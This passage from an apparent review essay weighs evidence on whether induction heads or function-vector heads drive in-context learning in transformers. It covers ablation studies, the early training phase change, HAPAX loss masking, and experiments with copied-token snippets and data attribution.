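All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. In each, as in Yin and Steinhardt's models, ablations with exclusion showed that function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss measure.

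After the first few tokens of a text, removing the 9% of heads with the highest function-vector scores raised the loss more than removing the 9% with the highest induction scores. The increase from removing function-vector heads then stayed about the same through the rest of the text, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing. The induction-head increase eventually became the larger one in the grown and looped models, but never in the standard model.

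An example with invented numbers shows what this does to the token-loss measure:

| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Without function-vector heads | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Without induction heads | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

Removing the function-vector heads worsens predictions at both positions, and by more than removing the induction heads does. But the damage is the same at both positions, so it cancels out, and the measure detects only the effect of removing the induction heads. The standard model behaved roughly like this. The token-loss results therefore show that induction heads become more useful as the text gets longer, as one would expect of heads that look for repetition, since a longer text contains more to repeat. They do not show that induction heads matter more than function-vector heads for predicting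 ordinary text.

Other results in the study suggest that the token-loss measure has little to do with how good a model is. As the three models trained, their few-shot performance rose while their token-loss measures fell, because predictions early in a text improved more than later ones. The looped model finished with a larger token-loss measure than the standard model, but its average loss was higher even at the end of the text.

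The grown and looped models also relied more on induction heads than the standard model. When the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, both the few-shot score and the token-loss measure fell further in these two models. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from just two heads in the original four layers, so duplication had copied the same mechanism. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance, but it suggests that how much of in-context learning comes from induction heads depends on how a model is built, even when the data are the same.

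### Do these results conflict?

The table sets out what each study measured and whether it protected the top function-vector heads when removing induction heads.

| Study | Measure | Function-vector heads protected? | Effect of removing induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, small attention-only models | token loss | no | almost all of the measure lost |
| Crosbie and Shutova | few-shot classification | no | much larger than for random heads |
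| Yin and Steinhardt | few-shot, 19 tasks | no | larger than for random heads, smaller than for function-vector heads |
| Yin and Steinhardt, over 1 billion parameters | few-shot, 19 tasks | yes | similar to random heads |
| Yin and Steinhardt, over 345 million parameters | token loss | yes | larger than for function-vector heads |
| *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning* | few-shot, 19 tasks | yes | smaller than for function-vector heads |
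| *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning* | token loss | yes | larger than for function-vector heads |

Most of the disagreement disappears when token loss and few-shot learning are considered separately. All three studies that measured token loss found that induction heads matter for it in at least some models, and the two that compared them with function-vector heads found that induction heads usually matter more. The studies still disagree about few-shot learning. Crosbie and Shutova found large effects after removing 1% of the heads in a model with 8 billion parameters, while Yin and Steinhardt found almost no effect in models of up to 7 billion.

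Yin and Steinhardt explain the difference by arguing that some of the heads Crosbie and Shutova removed were also function-vector heads. This probably accounts for part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Crosbie and Shutova got their 31.6-point drop by removing only about ten heads from Llama-3-8B. In the models Yin and Steinhardt studied, at most 15% of the top induction heads were also top function-vector heads. If Llama-3-8B is similar, only one or two of the ten would be. Those one or two might be very important, but nobody has shown that they are.

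The difference in tasks seems at least as likely an explanation. In every task that Crosbie and Shutova used, the answer is a label from a small set, and the examples in the prompt normally include it. A head can therefore solve the task by finding a similar example and copying its label. The few-shot tasks in the other studies are more varied. Those in the depth-growth study, which follows Yin and Steinhardt's evaluation, include translating English into German, naming the country a park is in and capitalising a letter. These answers usually don't appear among the examples, so copying is of little use. The model needs a representation of the task so that it can produce the answer from what it learned in training. The depth-growth study also includes a few classification tasks, but an average over 19 tasks could hide a large effect on two or three of them.

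The choice of ablation method could also contribute to the difference between the papers' results, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. Crosbie and Shutova replaced a head's output with its average over ordinary sentences, while Yin and Steinhardt used its average over few-shot prompts. The few-shot average removes less information because it keeps whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that an answer comes next. However, Yin and Steinhardt got similar results when they replaced the output with zeros, which removes that information too.

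The token position at which a study ablates the heads may matter more. The depth-growth study replaced a head's output at every position in its token-loss experiments, but in its few-shot experiments it did so only at the last position of the prompt and at the tokens the model then generated. Function-vector heads act at the last position, where the researchers also measured their scores, but induction heads may act earlier. In GPT-2 small's circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John, they act at the second "John", several words before the answer, so ablating them only at the last position would leave their effect intact. The study's few-shot results therefore probably understate the role of induction heads, and they differ from its token-loss results in how the heads were ablated as well as in what was measured. The same reservation applies to Yin and Steinhardt's few-shot results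 if they limited their ablations in the same way.

Removing Llama-3-8B's induction heads while keeping its function-vector heads, then running Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, would settle much of this, especially if the removal covered every position. If accuracy on "X H X H" still fell to about 60%, induction heads that don't also represent the task would be essential for few-shot classification. If it stayed near 90%, the earlier drop would be due to removing heads that also represent the task.

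The evidence so far suggests that induction heads are an important reason large models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, although no study has measured their share of this improvement. They probably help with few-shot tasks when the model can copy the answer from the prompt, but once training is over, they seem to contribute little when it can't. Olsson and colleagues' proposal that induction heads account for most in-context learning remains unproven for large models when in-context learning is measured by token loss, and it looks wrong for few-shot learning in general.

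### Measuring in-context learning by copying random tokens

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by how they copy random sequences and then looked for their effect on ordinary text. The two steps were independent, so they could have found no effect. Some later studies use random-token copying both to identify the heads and, after removing them, to measure what the studies call in-context learning.

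*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa) removes either the top induction head or the MLP block in the same layer from each of eight small models. The table shows how far each removal lowered the model's score for completing copied sequences. The last column shows how many standard deviations the head's effect was above the average for 24 random heads.

| Model | Drop without the head | Drop without the MLP block | Head compared with random heads |
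|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 small | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125m | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350m | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160m | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

In five of the eight models, removing the MLP block did more damage than removing the head. The head's effect was significantly larger than that of random heads only in the other three. Saldaña Ulloa therefore claims only that induction circuits play a causal role in in-context learning, not that attention matters more than the MLP layers.

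If in-context learning means copying a synthetic sequence, the modest claim is only that heads chosen for attending to the right place in a repeated random sequence help to copy such a sequence. This isn't completely circular, because a head's score measures only its attention, so removing the head might have made no difference to copying, as happened in GPT-2 small. But the result provides no evidence about translation, classification or the prediction of ordinary text.

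*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) helps explain the result for GPT-2 small. The study measured how much better the model predicts the second copy of a string of 128 random tokens than the first. Replacing the outputs of five induction heads with their averages removed 60.8% of this gain. Doing the same to a group of 30 heads that work closely together removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size. Most of the other heads in the group had almost no effect when removed alone, so they seem to act as backups. Removing a single head can therefore have little effect even when the model depends heavily on induction.

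The study calls what it measures "in-context copying", which is a more accurate name than "in-context learning". The 94.7% figure is easily mistaken for the share of in-context learning that induction heads explain, but a model can keep one ability without the other. Llama-2-7b could still translate after Feucht and colleagues disabled its token induction heads.

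## Does in-context learning depend on induction heads forming during training?

To find out whether a model needed induction heads to acquire its abilities, researchers have to observe or change its training. Ablating heads in the finished model can't show this.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of their 34 transformers throughout training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss measure stayed below 0.15 nats until the model had read about 2.5 billion tokens. It rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. Before the rise, the right token was typically at most 1.16 times as probable at token 500 of the context as at token 50. Afterward, it was about 1.5 times as probable.

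Induction heads appeared in the same window. The loss curve, which otherwise flattens steadily, also had a visible bump there, where the loss briefly fell faster than just before. The loss averages over all kinds of tokens, so learning arithmetic, for example, would hardly change it. A visible bump therefore means that a great many predictions changed. Before the window, a model's predictions largely stopped improving after about 50 tokens of context, but afterwards they kept improving well beyond that point. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

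Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change. It didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also occurred when they trained some small models on a different dataset. It takes up only 1 to 2% of training in their largest models. They estimate that more than 75% of the final token-loss gain develops during the phase change.

They also give reasons for caution. They had only 15 snapshots of the large models, so two events that seem simultaneous may not be. Other mechanisms may also contribute to the constant 0.4 nats later in training, because the loss at token 50 keeps falling and improving on a better starting point by the same amount is probably harder. They therefore consider their argument stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

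Their most serious alternative explanation is that induction heads and other mechanisms form at the same time because of a common cause. During the phase change, a model may be learning how to make heads in different layers work together, which induction heads require and other mechanisms that use several heads might too. Those other mechanisms could then produce much of the in-context learning that seems to come from induction heads.

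### Smeared keys

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. They mixed each position's key with the key of the position before it, so that no earlier head has to supply the previous token:

$$\tilde{k}_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h$$

Here k_j^h is the ordinary key of head h at position j, and α^h is a number that the model learns for each head. The function σ converts α^h into a value between 0 and 1. The head uses its ordinary keys when this value is 1, and each position uses the key of the token before it when the value is 0. In "lamp river seven cloud lamp", the key at "river" would then be the one for "lamp", so a head whose query matches "lamp" would attend to "river" without needing a previous-token head.

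If induction heads are the main source of the token-loss gain, one-layer models with these smeared keys should show it too, and deeper models might show it sooner. If they are only one source among several, part of the gain should come early and the rest at the usual time. The gain appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in models with two or more layers, which matches the first prediction.

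For one-layer models, this is good evidence against the common-cause explanation, because these models have no earlier heads for an induction head to use. It is weaker evidence for larger models, where several mechanisms could still develop together. Smeared keys also have uses other than induction. For instance, a head could learn that "York" matters more when "New" comes before it. Olsson and colleagues rate the experiment as medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but accept that other mechanisms may also contribute in larger models.

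Both lines of evidence also concern only the token-loss measure, so neither shows that a model must form induction heads before it can translate a word or name a capital city from a few examples.

### Training without a reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly by training a model that has little reason to form induction heads and seeing what it can still do. The study first appeared in November 2025 under a different title.

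They first tried to suppress the heads themselves, but copying helps so much in predicting ordinary text that the models kept learning it. In one attempt, they penalised the model for attending to the usual induction targets in its training text. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still learned to copy random sequences, because heads attended to a neighbouring position and got the information from there. In another, they trained a model of 160 million parameters and reset every head whose score rose above 0.3. This model ended up with three times as many heads above 0.25 as a normally trained one.

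The method that worked, HAPAX, changes what the model is rewarded for. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. HAPAX leaves a set M of positions out of the training loss:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

In other words, the prediction at position j doesn't count if the token to be predicted has already followed the same token earlier in the text. If a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice, and we treat "Dursley" as one token, the second "Dursley" doesn't count. If "Mrs Potter" appears later, the first "Potter" does count. The model still reads all the tokens, including those whose predictions don't count.

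Şahin and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models from scratch, one normally and one with HAPAX. Both used the Pythia settings and trained on the Pile for 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX removed 31.7% of those tokens from the loss. A stricter version also removed near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space before it. It treated two tokens as the same if their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.3, and it removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss.

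### How much copying disappeared?

The copying test gave the model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and the model had to predict the 25th. Compared with normal training, HAPAX reduced accuracy by 66% and the stricter version by 89%.

A control shows that training on fewer predictions doesn't by itself explain this. The researchers trained a third model for 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of positions, chosen at random. It copied the last token correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model at the same stage. If the normal model was still near 94% at the end of training, the HAPAX model had reached about 30% by then, so it seems to have kept learning to copy, but much more slowly.

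On repeated passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the HAPAX model's accuracy rose and then fell. Its peak accuracy was about the same as on passages shown only once, so the repetition didn't help.

The masking rule probably explains the later decline. After "Mrs", the only continuations that count toward the loss are ones that haven't followed "Mrs" before in that text, so the model can lower its loss by making the earlier continuations less likely. HAPAX therefore rewards avoiding repetition, in addition to removing the reward for copying.

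The attention heads fit this explanation. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and it developed gradually. Six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads made the repeated token less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model. Some of these heads would have counted as induction heads if judged by prefix-matching score alone.

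Şahin and colleagues also tested 28 extractive tasks, in which the answer appears in the prompt, using five examples each. The HAPAX model was significantly worse on 23 of them and better on one. Accuracy at picking the first of three words fell from 94.9% to 19.1%. That is below the one-third expected from choosing among the three words at random, which would make sense if the model avoids words it has just read. Accuracy at finding a person's name in a sentence fell from 72.0% to 19.9%. But the two models were about equally good at picking out a colour from a list of animals, at 63.4% and 60.2%, so a model with weak copying can still do some extractive tasks.

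### Tasks whose answer is not in the prompt

In an abstractive task, the model has to answer from what it learned in training. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for example, it should answer "Cairo". The researchers used 34 such tasks, again with five examples each. Eight of them involved translating single words into English from Chinese, French, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish.

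Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples. Naming a musician's instrument, for instance, has only four possible answers. As a control, the researchers repeated the tests using only examples whose answers differed from the right one. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Type of task | Normal model | HAPAX | Normal model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
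|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Plurals, past tense, synonyms, antonyms (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts and sequences, such as capitals or the next item (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| News topics, sentiment, common-sense questions (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

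The two models performed about equally well overall on ordinary prompts, with the HAPAX model better on 13 of the 22 tasks with a significant difference. When the examples excluded the right answer, it was better on 26 of 28. Şahin and colleagues infer that part of the normal model's accuracy came from copying answers from the examples, and that the HAPAX model kept the ability to produce new answers.

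The first inference is sound, but the control favours HAPAX. In the sentiment task, the answer is either "positive" or "negative", so if the right answer is excluded, all five examples carry the wrong one. A model that copies will then fail, while one that avoids repetition can succeed without understanding the text. The normal model got 2.7% right and the HAPAX model 36.8%. In a later pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 20.6% and 86.7%. These results probably reflect avoidance of repetition more than recognition of sentiment. With ordinary prompts, the same bias against repetition hurts HAPAX, which got 17.4% on sentiment, far below the 50% that guessing would give.

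The best evidence comes from tasks with many possible answers, where excluding the right one makes little difference. On most of these, the HAPAX model did at least as well as the normal one. It formed 76.6% of plurals correctly, compared with 63.9% for the normal model, and 78.2% of past tenses, compared with 55.3%. It also scored 42.3% on capital cities, compared with 29.6%, and a model can't work out that Egypt's capital is Cairo just by copying or avoiding earlier answers. The clearest exception was capitalising a whole word, where the HAPAX model scored 59.0% and the normal model 78.2%, perhaps because that task is close to copying.

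Both models did poorly on several tasks. The HAPAX model translated 11.9% of French words correctly and found 2.4% of synonyms, and the normal model did no better. Scores this low make comparing the two models a weak test. Both models did better on most tasks with five examples in the prompt than with one, so they were learning something from the examples.

The stricter version of HAPAX averaged 10.9% accuracy with ordinary prompts and 12.8% with answers excluded, both lower than the normal model's. But it translated better than either of the other models, averaging 7.9%. The researchers had expected some damage, because this version also discards training signal that has nothing to do with copying. Its lower average therefore doesn't show that the missing abilities needed induction heads.

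### The order of events

The timing also suggests that these few-shot abilities don't depend on the phase change. Şahin and colleagues repeated the 1-billion-parameter experiment with two other random seeds, on different hardware. In the normal models, the token-loss measure peaked at step 1,600, after about 3.4 billion tokens, within the window Olsson and colleagues reported. Accuracy on abstractive tasks, with answers excluded, stayed below 3% until step 3,000, or about 6.3 billion tokens. It then rose in the normal and HAPAX models together.

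In the normal models, induction heads therefore came before few-shot learning, as one would expect if few-shot learning built on them. But the HAPAX models started learning the tasks at the same time as the normal models, without an abrupt change. They also developed function-vector heads, which again mattered more for these tasks than heads with high prefix-matching scores. Some of their heads had concept copying scores similar to those in the normal model. In other models, some function-vector heads start out as induction heads and some concept heads start out as token copiers, but neither kind seems to need a stage of strong copying.

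The token-loss measure, by contrast, stayed near zero for a while in the HAPAX models and then became negative, meaning that their predictions were worse at token 500 than at token 50. Text contains more repetition the further one reads, and these models had learned to avoid repeating.

Şahin and colleagues then calculated the measure using only texts in which induction could predict neither token 50 nor token 500. The difference between the normal and HAPAX models disappeared, and so did the sudden jump in the normal model. The jump that Olsson and colleagues discovered therefore comes mostly from the model learning to use repetition. The model learns to use context in other ways gradually, and the standard measure largely hides this.

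Copying still helps a lot in predicting text. At step 5,000, the loss on held-out text was 2.67 nats for the normal model, 2.70 for the model with random positions left out, and 3.76 for the HAPAX model. Some of the HAPAX model's higher loss must come from actively avoiding repetition, so the difference overstates how much the loss would rise if a model were only unable to copy.

### Does more practice at copying help?

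If induction heads are a foundation for few-shot learning, training that strengthens them should improve few-shot learning. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters.

They compared four training regimes that used the same amount of computation:

- natural text from the Pile only;
- natural text with added snippets of 20 random tokens followed by an exact copy;
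- the same, but with the copy in reverse order;
- a random mixture of forward and reversed snippets.

At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the results are averages over three runs.

The training regimes did about equally well on 14 standard benchmarks with a few examples in the prompt. Average scores were between 22 and 25 at all three model sizes, and the best regime with snippets always scored within 0.3 points of natural text alone. This comparison isn't very informative, since the benchmarks include school mathematics and multiple-choice questions that models this small can hardly answer.

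The other test used 19 simple tasks with ten examples each, such as capitalising a word, giving the next item in a sequence or choosing a word from a list. The regimes again performed similarly at the two smaller sizes. At 1 billion parameters, natural text alone was clearly best.

Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets reliably strengthened induction heads without improving few-shot learning. Their measurements support this for the smaller models, where strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the network with snippets and were slightly more numerous. But in the largest models, with 1 billion parameters, natural text alone produced earlier and higher peaks, and 12 heads had a positive score, compared with 6 in the best regime with snippets. Natural text alone also gave better few-shot results at this size, so the models with the clearest few-shot difference don't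 support the conclusion.

The researchers also removed the highest-scoring 2% of heads in each layer, which is one head because the layers have so few. The table shows the percentage change in the average score on the 19 tasks, with the effect of removing random heads in brackets.

| Training regime | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
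| Forward copies | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| Reversed copies | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| Mixture | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

Removing induction heads did the most damage after training on natural text alone. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets created several heads that can stand in for one another, so losing one matters less. This is plausible, but one random removal improved the score by 17%, so the smaller differences in the table could be noise. Copying can also solve only some of the 19 tasks, and the average doesn't show whether those tasks or the others suffered.

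The snippets also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity in the smallest models was 25.8 or 26.2 with snippets and 21.8 without. In the largest, it was 14.9 with snippets and 14.1 without. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that this may be because the snippets replaced natural text. Their experiment shows that copying random tokens is a poor substitute for training on natural text, at least in these amounts, but it isn't good evidence that induction heads play no part in how few-shot learning develops.

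### Which texts build induction heads?

Natural text evidently contains enough repetition for induction heads to form without synthetic data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tried to find out which texts cause the heads to form. They studied four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, during the part of training when the heads appear.

They estimated the influence of each training text z on a head h with

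$$I(z) = -\nabla_h L(z)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_h f$$

L(z) is the model's loss on the text, and f measures the head's performance, for example by its prefix-matching score. ∇_h is the gradient with respect to that head's weights only, and H is a matrix that describes how the loss curves as those weights change. A positive value means counting the text more heavily in training should improve the head.

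The most influential texts were highly repetitive. They included XML files with the same tags over and over, LaTeX documents, program code and database rows. One consisted of the letters "Aczg" repeated many times. The top 10% of texts accounted for up to half of the total influence. Most of the texts that influenced one induction head also influenced the others.

When Chen and colleagues retrained the models but left the most influential texts (at most 10% of the total) out of the weight updates, induction heads formed more slowly. Repeating those texts made the heads form faster. Leaving out or repeating random texts had little effect. In both cases, the heads eventually reached similar scores. They kept developing even while the researchers ignored 95% of the training texts in the window. Influential texts were also spread evenly through training instead of arriving just before the heads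 formed. The abrupt change therefore doesn't seem to need a special batch of data. Repetitive files speed it up, but other texts contain enough repetition for the heads to form.

In-context learning, measured by token loss, also lagged when these interventions delayed the heads and improved sooner when they made the heads form early. Chen and colleagues describe this as direct causal evidence that induction heads are a foundation of in-context learning, though they admit there may be hidden confounders.

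The evidence is weaker than that description suggests, because Chen and colleagues changed the training text and not the heads alone. Repetitive files could also teach a model other ways of using repetition. More importantly, the only measure of in-context learning was a version of the token-loss measure on WikiText-2, and the HAPAX results show that sudden gains on this measure come mainly from copying. The results therefore show only that training on repetitive text helps a model predict repeated text sooner. Chen and colleagues did not test few-shot learning, and models this small would probably have done very badly at it.

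### Which abilities need copying circuits to develop?

These experiments suggest that a model must develop copying to repeat text and to show the usual jump in the token-loss measure. Copying also seems necessary for many few-shot tasks whose answer is in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova's ablations in larger models are consistent with this, since the answers to their tasks usually appeared among the examples.

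For the second group of tasks, however, HAPAX can't fully distinguish a model that is unable to copy from one that has learned not to. A fairer experiment would exclude from the training loss every prediction that follows a token seen earlier in the text, whether or not the pair of tokens repeats. The model would gain nothing from copying or from avoiding repetition. In web text, about 60% of tokens have occurred earlier in the same few thousand tokens, so this would discard only somewhat more of the training signal than the stricter version of HAPAX does.

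Forming plurals, recalling capitals and translating single words don't seem to need the abrupt change, but they may still need some induction heads. The main HAPAX model still had one strong induction head and about a third of the normal model's ability to copy random sequences, which might be enough to help other mechanisms develop. The stricter version copied much less, but it was also worse at most of these abilities, though not at translation.

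These results come from small training runs. The largest HAPAX experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 52.4 billion tokens, whereas Llama-3-8b, one of the models in the ablation studies, trained on more than 15 trillion. That HAPAX model again kept up with normal training on abstractive tasks, scoring 25.2% with ordinary prompts against the normally trained model's 23.0%, so the result shows no sign of weakening with size over this small range. But the main run stopped at step 19,900. In the Pythia models, which have the same settings, function-vector heads kept getting stronger until step 143,000. If induction heads matter for that later growth, or for harder tasks that only larger models can do, these experiments would not have shown it.

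The results show that a model can learn to name capitals from examples without a sudden rise in copying, but normally trained models go through that rise first. Their function-vector heads may still develop out of induction heads simply because those heads are already there.
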